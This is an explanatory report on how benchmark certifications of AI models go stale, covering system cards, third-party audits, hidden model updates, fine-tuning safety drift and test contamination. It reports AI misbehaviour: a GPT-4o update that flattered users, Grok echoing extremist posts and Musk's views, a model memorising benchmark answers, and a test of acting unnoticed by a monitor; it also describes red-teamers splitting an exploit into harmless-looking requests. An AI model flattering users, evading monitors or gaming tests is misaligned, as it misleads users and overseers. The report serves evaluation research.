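# Continuous adversarial re-evaluation and one-off benchmark certification of AI models

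## What a benchmark result certifies

Developers, buyers and regulators rely on tests to judge what an AI model can do and how safely it behaves. In one-off benchmark certification, someone runs the tests once, usually shortly before release, and others then treat the score as a lasting judgment of the model. In continuous adversarial re-evaluation, testers keep attacking the model after release, and they renew, amend or withdraw the earlier judgment based on what they find. Both approaches depend on knowing exactly what a test result covers.

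### Versions and configurations

A large language model produces text by passing its input through billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets in training. During training the developer saves copies of the weights, called snapshots, and eventually releases one of them. A model version is one such fixed set of weights. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers and users reach it over the internet, so the provider can change what a product name refers to at any time. Anyone can download and modify the weights of an open-weight model. A derivative is a model made by altering another through further training (fine-tuning), merging or compression.

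A model's behavior depends on both its weights and its configuration. The configuration consists of the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), the tools it can use, filters that block certain requests, sampling settings that control how much randomness goes into each answer, the numerical precision of the calculations and, in recent models, an effort setting for how long the model reasons before answering.

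Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, shows how much a model's configuration can affect its test results. A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, its safeguards and the decision to release it. Fable and Mythos have identical weights, but Fable is released to the general public with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, some of which are relaxed in Mythos for vetted organisations. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in seven languages through its programming interface (API), with no system prompt, and 94.67% of the responses were harmless. On the consumer website, with a near-final version of the production system prompt, 99.53% were harmless. The failure rate was therefore 5.33% through the API and 0.47% on the website, an elevenfold difference that Anthropic attributes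 to the safety instructions in the prompt.

Rankings can also depend on a setting. On FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, Fable 5.1 scored slightly above its predecessor, Fable 5, at low and medium effort and below it at every higher setting. At high effort, Fable 5.1 made more small, unrequested edits, which the grading rules count as failures.

A benchmark score may also reflect answers from more than one model. On most interfaces, when Fable 5.1's filters flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. In one set of coding runs where Claude Opus 5 was the substitute, it completed at least one turn in 72% of runs, but under 1% of all turns. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page of outside benchmark scores for the successor model, accordingly lists its headline score of 65 under a named configuration, "Max, Default Fallback".

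### How a score becomes a certificate

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models on equal terms. A snapshot evaluation tests one fixed version once, in one configuration, and produces a measurement. A certification adds a statement by the developer or a third party that the tested version met a stated standard. Readers often make that inference themselves, as when a buyer treats a high score as assurance that the model is fit for use.

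Part of the reason is that buyers have little else to go on. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) compare them to buyers in the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", who discount every seller's claims because they cannot tell good products from bad ones. They cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

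A well-formed claim has five parts: version, configuration, test, threshold and date. The table lists them for two results that Anthropic published for Mythos 5.1 in September.

| Part of the claim | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (technical work in a command-line environment) | Long-form virology (planning how to acquire a pathogen) |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Final snapshot of Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5.1, though several scores in this group came from an earlier snapshot without harmlessness safeguards |
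| Configuration | Anthropic's Claude Code program in "bare" mode, maximum effort | Absent; Anthropic refers to earlier cards for details of the test |
| Test | 66 tasks, 10 trials each | Two multi-step tasks |
| Threshold | None | A score above 0.80 counts as notable |
| Date of the run | Absent | Absent |
| Result | 60.9% | 0.81 and 0.87 |

Anthropic reports its Terminal-Bench results carefully, giving a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points and comparing its set-up with the public leaderboard. Opus 5 scored 51.8% on the leaderboard and 52.3% in Anthropic's own runs. Fable 5.1, which has the same weights as Mythos, scored 55.8%. The 5.1-point gap between these two models is about two standard errors of the difference, so the safeguards probably account for some of it, though it might be due to chance.

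A coding benchmark has little need for a pass mark, and Anthropic does not present 60.9% as one. A reader who treats the number as a certificate is assuming a threshold without stating it, which is a problem. Anthropic does publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities, where a high score indicates greater risk. Mythos 5.1 exceeded the threshold on both virology tasks, and Anthropic treats the model as able to significantly help people with basic technical training produce known weapons.

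Anthropic's more serious biological threshold is the point at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. To decide whether a model has reached it, Anthropic relies on judgement across many tests and expert ratings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the next version's card, agreed that the model stayed below this threshold but complained that readers cannot tell what higher number would have triggered it. Relying on judgement is defensible, since no single score could establish that a model replaces an expert, but it means that outsiders cannot say in advance which result at the next test would overturn the verdict.

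The missing run date matters because a publication date is a poor substitute. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, published its evaluation of Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, but the observations were of an early snapshot and dated from 23 September, 47 days earlier. METR (2026) referred readers to a newer assessment based on much more internal information, which it had published in the meantime.

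The test needs to be identified as carefully as the model. Anthropic recently updated its implementation of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions with images. Under the old implementation, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56; under the new one, they scored 0.55 and 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, which is a good reason not to rank the models by them. When another model grades the answers, the grader is also part of the test. The DRACO paper, which introduces a benchmark of research reports, found that the choice of grader can shift scores by 10 to 25 points while preserving the order of the systems. Anthropic used a different grader because the original was no longer available.

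A benchmark report can misstate even the model version and configuration. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June and corrected it two days later. Figures in three sections had said "Mythos" instead of "Fable", and the company had given the wrong effort level for Fable's best performance on another benchmark. Anthropic deserves credit for the changelog, but anyone who copied those figures on the first day had a claim about the wrong model or effort level.

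### Three meanings of certification

People use "certification" loosely for three things that carry very different weight: a developer's own published results, a third party's evaluation of a model, and a formal certificate issued against a standard.

Most of the evidence in a system card comes from the developer. Anthropic ran the majority of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house and judged the results against thresholds it had written itself. A developer can test early snapshots and versions without safeguards, which few outsiders ever get to test, but it also has the most to gain from a good result.

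Third-party evaluators have less at stake than the developer, but they usually work on the developer's terms. METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, with ten business days of API access. It relied mainly on background knowledge of earlier models and on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. Three weeks later, METR (2026) presented its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 as evidence rather than a certificate, stating that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

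In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose grading audits on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much the auditor must take on trust. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible.

An independent body issues a formal certificate after checking that something conforms to a published standard. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 allows this for AI, but it covers an organisation's management system, so a company could hold the certificate while one of its models behaved badly. Papakonstantinou and colleagues, who compared ten governance instruments, rate the standard strong on assurance but give it no credit for evidence of real-world impact. They find that two other schemes, IEEE CertifAIEd and the Swiss-developed Digital Trust Label, come closer to what a buyer needs, but that neither combines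 a governance baseline, risk controls and independently verified benefits in a form that market participants can understand. They argue for a new kind of certification, so they have a stake in finding gaps, but the point about ISO/IEC 42001 follows from the standard's scope.

As of late 2026, general-purpose models have developers' results and some third-party evaluations. Formal certificates that a specific version of one of these models met a safety standard, with a pass mark and an expiry date, do not appear to be in general use.

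Recertification is a new assessment, made after a change or a set time, that renews, revises or withdraws an earlier statement. It is mostly a proposal. Brundage and colleagues argue that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to state the conditions under which they are valid and to lapse automatically once a key condition fails. Some laws already require reassessment, but what developers visibly do as a routine is publish a new system card for a new model, which is different from reassessing the old one.

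There are partial precedents. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage was very low for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and for future models within a specified scope. A written scope at least lets readers tell when the claim no longer applies. In the September 2026 card, Anthropic reviewed which claims in its August risk report Mythos 5.1 had weakened. It upheld the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, although Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as the earlier Mythos Preview on a test of acting without a monitor noticing. This is close to recertification, except that the developer both makes the claim and renews it.

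### Fixed tests and adversarial evaluation

An ordinary benchmark measures a model's average performance on a fixed set of tasks. Every model gets the same questions, regardless of its earlier answers. This keeps scores comparable, but it leaves the test vulnerable to contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or close copies of them. Average performance is also a poor guide to how a model behaves when someone is trying to make it fail.

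In adversarial evaluation, people or programs search for inputs that make the model fail. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Even if the average success rate on a benchmark is only 0.5%, an attacker who makes 400 attempts at that rate has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from refusals and a good filter may stop a whole family of attacks at once. The formula therefore shows why persistence matters but should not be used as a forecast.

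The result of a search therefore depends on the effort behind it. Evaluators use prompts, tools and computing time to bring out what a model can do, and they call this effort elicitation. Weak elicitation can make a model look safer or less capable than it is.

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards on a fixed collection of harmful exchanges and in an adversarial test. The filters reached the ceiling of the fixed test, so it cannot measure further improvement. In the adversarial test, a second language model acts as the attacker. It has 400 calls to the target, is told which requests the safeguards blocked, and can rewind the conversation to try another route. An automated check confirms whether it achieved a concrete goal, such as encrypting a victim's files. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 in this test.

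Human testers found an attack that a fixed list of harmful requests would probably miss. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on Fable 5.1 and never got a complete working exploit from it alone. But in ten sessions its testers split an attack into requests that looked defensive or educational, and in four of those sessions they obtained an exploit with the help of a weaker model. Anthropic's policy permits the individual requests, and Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable material on their own. The finding is limited to the tasks, hours and methods these testers had.

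Fixed benchmarks and adversarial evaluations are both part of a longer sequence. An evaluator tests a version, and the developer releases it or something close to it. Then the weights, the configuration or the attackers' methods change. Somebody has to detect the change and decide whether it is material, meaning large enough that nobody can assume the earlier result still holds. If it is, an evaluator has to retest. The recertification lag is the time between the publication of a changed model and the publication of its assessment. The sequence can repeat quickly. The September card was ten weeks old when Anthropic released the next version on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

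## How models change after they have been tested

The release of Fable 5.2 was easy to notice because the model came with a new name and a new system card, but many changes come with neither. A hosted model's weights, system prompt, tools and the software that runs it can all change while the product keeps its name. Open-weight models change in the copies that people make and pass on.

### New weights under an old name

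Only the provider can replace the weights of a hosted model, and outsiders find out if the provider tells them or if the answers change noticeably. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, and found that performance had become much better on some tasks and much worse on others. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and within a year had made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness without changing its name.

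In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company builds an update by testing many small adjustments separately and then combining them into one model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a training reward for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

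OpenAI's offline evaluations of the combined model, which are fixed test sets covering areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. Its safety evaluations, which can block a launch, dealt mostly with harm by malicious users and high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. In an A/B test, where a small group of users gets the new version, people seemed to like it. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and launched. User approval was a poor test for sycophancy, since people tend to approve of a model that flatters them.

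OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It watched the early signals over the weekend and changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode. In less than a week, the name "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT had referred to the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with a patched prompt, and the old weights again. Anyone who tested the model on the Saturday and published a week later would have described a version that ChatGPT no longer offered.

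OpenAI did not announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had said too little. It has since promised to explain even small updates, to add sycophancy tests to the launch process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch. But its account includes no sycophancy scores from before or after the update, so the size of the change remains unknown.

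### System prompts

Changing a system prompt doesn't require retraining the model. One employee can do it in minutes, and the change takes effect at once for every user. Outsiders can see the change only if the provider publishes the prompt or lets users read it. In 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI made a series of such changes to Grok, its chatbot on the social network X.

In February, users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, said that a recent hire had added the line and that the company removed it as soon as people pointed it out (Fortune, 2025). Users could catch this change because xAI had left the prompt readable.

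The next known change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, when someone modified the prompt of the Grok bot on X without xAI's required review, according to a company statement reproduced by Neowin (2025). Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts, including one with a picture of a dog. A New York Times reporter documented the behaviour the same day, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). xAI restored the earlier prompt and promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, tighten its reviews and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

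Less than two months later, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July accidentally restored outdated instructions and was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot. xAI ran experiments in which it removed parts of the prompt, and concluded that three passages were to blame. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". The other two told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. A reviewer could easily have approved those two as ordinary style advice, but on a platform with extremist posts they led Grok to echo the extremists.

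Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, noticed that the line about political correctness was missing from xAI's published prompt history, which the company was updating by hand. A published prompt is useful evidence only if it is the one in use, and outsiders usually cannot check this.

The New York Times measured the effect of the prompt changes by asking Grok the same questions over time. The Decoder reported that by 11 July, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. The article attributes most of the shift to simple prompt edits.

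The prompt does not explain every change. Grok did not go back to its earlier answers after xAI removed the February instruction. In tests in April it no longer named Musk and Trump as leading sources of misinformation, although xAI said that the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder suspected further training or another hidden control. Another possible explanation is that the posts Grok draws on from X had changed. When someone called for transparency about controls other than the prompt, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

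### Tools and live sources

Providers often announce new tools because they are selling points, but what those tools retrieve is harder to track. When a model can search the web, its answers depend partly on pages that third parties write and revise, so its behaviour can change even when the provider has changed nothing.

Soon after xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, the model showed two unwanted behaviors, according to the company's explanation, which Willison quotes. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web because it had none, found the viral "MechaHitler" meme and gave that as its answer. When they asked "What do you think?", it searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the topic and aligned its answer with theirs. xAI edited the prompt to stop both behaviors.

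An evaluator could have found the second fault before release by asking the model for opinions with the search tool switched on. A June test of the same model and tool would have missed the surname fault, because the meme that the search later found came out of the incident on 8 July. A configuration record that lists "web search: on" is accurate in both months, so it does not show that the search results had changed.

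### Serving software

A layer of software between the weights and the user sends each request to a server, performs the calculations and picks each token (a word or part of a word) from the probabilities that the model computes. Providers routinely revise this layer, mostly to make it faster or cheaper, and outsiders cannot see it. In August and September 2025, three faults in this layer, which overlapped in time, made several of Anthropic's Claude models worse for weeks, although the weights did not change. Anthropic described the faults in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September.

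| Fault | Began | Models and traffic affected | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour on 31 August | 4 September, with the rollout to Anthropic's own platforms and Google Cloud complete by 16 September |
| A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips made unsuitable tokens likely, such as Thai characters in an English answer | 25 August | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, Sonnet 4 until 2 September | 2 September |
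| New code for choosing tokens exposed a hidden fault in a compiler | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) | Haiku 3.5 for certain, Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 traffic possibly | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The third fault began with an attempt to improve accuracy. In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token, because some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, and they could rank different tokens first. Engineers added a workaround. In August they fixed what they took to be the root cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a second problem. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results. This happened only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), so the same prompt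 could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic tests changes like these with benchmarks and safety evaluations, and releases the changes to a small group first. Its evaluations missed the deterioration users were reporting. Anthropic says this was because the evaluations were noisy, Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, the faults differed between platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

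A benchmark may also miss a fault that affects only a small share of requests. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, a test of 1,000 single questions contains about eight affected ones. Even if the fault made the model get all eight wrong, the score would fall by only 0.8 percentage points, half or less of the standard error that Anthropic reported for Terminal-Bench a year later. Users of Claude Code were more exposed, because a coding session can involve many requests. About 30% of them had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and the system then tended to send their later messages there too, so some users were affected much more than the average.

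A tester's choice of platform also mattered. Developers can use Claude through Anthropic's own service, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. Only Anthropic's service had the second and third faults, and the routing fault never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock. In the last week of August, two evaluators testing Sonnet 4 on different platforms could have reached different results without either making a mistake.

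Some users noticed a decline early in August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their reports from ordinary complaints, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. It fixed the routing fault 30 days after the fault began. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the incident as resolved on 17 September. The company has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems. The continuous tests are more important for a routing fault, because a test that bypasses the live router cannot detect it.

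### Fine-tuned derivatives

Open-weight models avoid much of this uncertainty. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep them, compare them byte for byte with the published file and repeat an old test years later. But many people use altered copies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to powerful models, argues that a safety evaluation does not transfer to a model's derivatives, which nobody is obliged to test before people use them. Unlike a provider that offers fine-tuning of a hosted model, the developer of an open-weight model cannot detect abuse or revoke access.

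Most fine-tuning has an innocent purpose, such as teaching a model medical vocabulary or a company's style of customer service. Researchers have therefore asked whether harmless training data can accidentally change a model's safety. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) briefly trained six small models from Google, Meta and Microsoft on Dolly, a public set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers. They used LoRA, which reduces computation by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones. They then gave each model 2,400 prompts, many of them chosen to provoke abuse, and used an automatic classifier to count the toxic replies. The rate of toxic replies rose from 0.6% to 6.0% for Google's Gemma-2-2B. It also rose for four other models, while Meta's Llama-2-7B showed no credible change.

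Hawkins and colleagues also tested popular derivatives that others had uploaded to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Even a derivative's stated purpose was a poor predictor of how often it would give toxic replies. A version of Llama-2-7B altered to refuse less gave toxic replies to 10% of the prompts, while a version of Gemma-2-2B with a similar purpose did so for 0.8%, barely more than the original Gemma model.

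Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how often models carried out unsafe requests. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and Alpaca, two general datasets of 14,624 examples each, with safety-related questions removed. They saved a copy of the model after each of five passes through the data. Repeating every run five times, and adding a further experiment, gave them 150 fine-tuned copies. They put 440 unsafe requests to each copy, and another model judged whether it had complied. Compliance rose substantially for both models on both datasets, although the size of the increase varied with the random seed of the training run.

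In a further experiment, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from both datasets but replaced the human-written answers with Llama-3.2-1B's own, then trained the model on them. Compliance rose much less than it had with the human-written answers. On the Dolly questions, the model became safer after the first epoch but ended slightly less safe than it had started. The fine-tuning procedure was the same in both cases, so most of the loss of safety probably comes from training on text unlike the model's own.

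A year later, three of the same researchers contributed to a larger study with milder results. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets, including school mathematics and science questions, and tried four LoRA settings for each combination of model and dataset. They tested safety with 1,840 questions from several benchmarks. Safety generally fell during the first two epochs and then recovered. After the fifth epoch, the two models with 8 billion parameters were about as safe as they had been at the start. Qwen-3-4B, which started with a high rate of harmful answers, had improved, while Llama-3.2-1B was worse on average.

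The two studies have consistent results for Llama-3.2-1B, the only model they share. Their other results may differ partly because they counted harm differently. The first study counted every unsafe request that a model carried out, even if, for example, its response to a request for hate speech was essentially harmless. The second relied mainly on Llama Guard, a classifier that looks for harmful content. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied both measures to the same fine-tuned models, the results did not match.

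They also found a fault in the second measure. After training on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, some models answered safety questions with a single letter or word, and Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. A loss of ability therefore looked like a loss of safety. Studies that don't check whether the answers make sense may overstate the loss of safety in such cases.

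The amount of training also matters. The software library *SafeTune* (2026) compares models before and after fine-tuning on a combined measure of refusals from seven benchmarks. After one epoch on harmless data, 15 of 16 fine-tuned models scored below their originals, and the largest gap was 64.5 percentage points. One epoch falls within the period in which Vishnubhotla and colleagues found safety at its lowest, so longer training might have given a less uniform result, but the finding still applies to models fine-tuned for one epoch.

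Specialised models show the same mixed results. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* reports the effects of training models of up to 8 billion weights on 5,000 pairs of real customer-support messages about bookings. The average share of strong refusals to unsafe requests fell from 42.6% to single digits, and the damage was greatest when the messages contained personal information. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports 14 comparisons between a medical model and its general-purpose counterpart. The medical model had a lower rate of safety violations in seven of them, and there was no significant difference overall (p = 0.451). The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3 and OpenBioLLM were less safe. The small version of Google's MedGemma was less safe than its counterpart, and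 the large version was safer.

The broadest of these comparisons, *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026), covers 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones. It found large changes, and the same model often improved on some safety tests while getting worse on others. The researchers conclude that evaluating the original model is not enough to manage the risks of its derivatives.

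This evidence suggests that fine-tuning a small model on harmless data often weakens its refusals, sometimes leaves them unchanged and occasionally strengthens them. Neither the subject of the training data nor the size of the model reliably predicts the effect. Nearly all of these experiments used models with 8 billion weights or fewer, so they are weaker evidence about the largest open-weight models. The original model's safety score gives buyers of a fine-tuned version a reason to expect some safety training, but it cannot replace a test of that version.

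### Altered and repackaged copies

Some people deliberately remove a model's safety behaviour. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted models altered in this way on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. It found 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies of them, an average of 2.4 copies per original. One producer's 192 originals account for roughly 1,800 of the copies, more than nine each, while the other originals average about two.

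Production of altered models has accelerated. Makers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before an automated tool appeared in November 2025, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. One account covered 72 model families in 79 days. Uploads of originals and copies together reached between 879 and 1,077 a month in early 2026, or around 30 a day. 10a Labs does not report how soon after a model's release the first altered version appears, which is the figure an evaluator would most need to schedule a retest.

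The counts are approximate because a language model sorted the candidates without human checks, and the researchers did not measure its error rate. They also searched only one website, so the counts omit private copies and copies on other sites. Their claim that removing an original does little to reduce supply is plausible, because separate accounts hold the copies. The claim is less certain when a large distributor's account disappears. One account that had published 936 copies has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, and 10a Labs does not show how many of those copies survive elsewhere.

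A refusal score for an open-weight model does not apply to derivatives modified to refuse less. Tests of dangerous capabilities remain more relevant to these derivatives, since someone who removes the safeguards usually wants to keep the abilities. If a developer certifies an open-weight model as safe because it refuses harmful requests, that certification therefore covers only unaltered copies.

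Even ordinary copies of the same model differ. Many users run a compressed version, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a laptop. *EvoCache* (2026), a study of how to deliver models to web browsers faster, audited the 1,000 most-downloaded repositories in GGUF, a common format for compressed models. Of the 100 most popular models, 61 were available from at least two independent publishers. The researchers also compared packages from different publishers that had the same model name and compression setting. In 724 of 738 groups (98.1%), the packages had no identical model file in common.

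Different files may behave the same way, and the audit did not test behaviour. Strong compression may affect behaviour, though. Fraser and colleagues cite earlier experiments which suggested that models stored at 2 bits per weight were more vulnerable than those stored at 4 or 8. Evaluators can at least publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that is easy to compute from the file and lets users check that they have the tested version.

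### Models that learn during use

Each change described so far takes a model from one fixed state to another, and an evaluator can test each state if they do so before the next change. A model that learns during use keeps changing, so it has no fixed state to test.

Memory is a mild form of change after testing. A chatbot with memory stores notes from earlier conversations and adds them to later ones. The weights stay fixed, but each user gradually ends up with a different configuration. A test on a new account, with an empty memory, covers only the starting point. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad effect.

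Models are harder to test if they update their own weights as they work, which is called continual learning. If all users share one set of weights, the model tested in the morning may differ from the one people use that afternoon. If each user or company has its own set, there is a separate model to test for each one. Testers can pause the learning to run a normal test, but the result starts to go out of date as soon as learning resumes.

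In the booking study, fine-tuning on 5,000 pairs of customer-support messages removed most of the strong refusals. A busy support service could handle that many messages in a day, so a model that learns in use could see enough text in a day's ordinary work to weaken its refusals. The effect might be milder than in the study if the updates are smaller or safety examples are mixed in.

An evaluator of such a system could test the learning process as well as the model by starting from a known copy, feeding it realistic and hostile streams of conversation, and measuring its safety at intervals. The developer could also limit how far the weights may move, save copies regularly, and return to an earlier one if a test fails. A certificate would then cover a starting point, a learning method and a permitted range of change, and it would be valid only while someone kept checking that the model stayed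 within that range.

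## How a fixed test weakens while the model stays the same

An evaluator can avoid all of these changes by downloading an open-weight model and keeping the file. The old test result may still become a poor guide to that model, because the world around the test changes. Test questions leak into training data and onto the web (contamination), so scores are too high. The best models reach the top of the scale (saturation), so the test no longer shows how much more they can do. Evaluators learn to get more out of the same model (better elicitation), which shows that earlier scores for dangerous abilities were too low. Attackers also find inputs that the original testers did not try, so the old report makes the model look safer than it is.

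### Contamination

A contaminated score is wrong from the day of the test, but people may not find out until much later. In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from public software projects that developers widely used to compare models. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it 18 months after its release. The company used one of its models to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task. Each of the three could reproduce the original programmer's fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI gives examples but doesn't report the overall share of tasks affected, so it is unknown how much contamination inflated the scores.

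The benchmark also contained faulty tasks, which made the contamination harder to see. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that an earlier model had failed to solve consistently and found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). Many had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that failed those 82 tasks and solved all the others would score about 84%, and the best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore reflect more memorization of the test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description never mentioned, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes.

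OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%, so roughly ten points of the top score must come from broken tasks. Some of these have tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

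Developers try to remove test questions from their training data, but their filters mostly look for matching text. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for training tasks that teach the same solution as a test question in different words. They searched all of the later-stage training data of Olmo 3, a model with public training data, and a 1% sample of the rest. They found at least one such duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a set from programming competitions. In their tests, five standard filtering methods together removed about 11% of the competition duplicates, and seven together removed under 1% of the MBPP duplicates.

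Spiesberger and colleagues then measured the effect on MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning. They wrote four variants of each question in one half of the test and mixed them into 10,000 ordinary training examples, matching the rate per question they had estimated for MBPP. After ten passes through the data, three small models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than copies trained without the variants. The variants made up 5% of the training data, which is a lot for one benchmark, and the researchers had found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo's data. The experiment therefore shows how much this kind of contamination can raise a score, but not that any published MuSR score is inflated. Training on variants can also improve performance on other tests. Models trained on variants of MBPP scored 67.0% on a different coding test, up from 55.3%.

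A model that can search the web may find the answers during the test. This form of contamination can get worse after release even if the model stays the same, because people keep posting and copying test questions. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research on six medical benchmarks and read its search records. On MedMCQA, one of the older benchmarks, the agent came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. It was right about 97% of the time when a page revealed the answer, and 84% of the time when its search results only included benchmark-related web addresses.

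Wang and colleagues estimate that such leaks raise scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The agent found full answers to only three of those questions, which could add about two points at most. The rest of the estimate must come from weaker leaks or from differences in difficulty between the question groups the researchers compared.

### Saturation

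A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer separate the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this for 60 text benchmarks by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the gap that chance alone might produce. If *s*₁ and *s*₅ are the two scores and *n* is the number of questions, their index is

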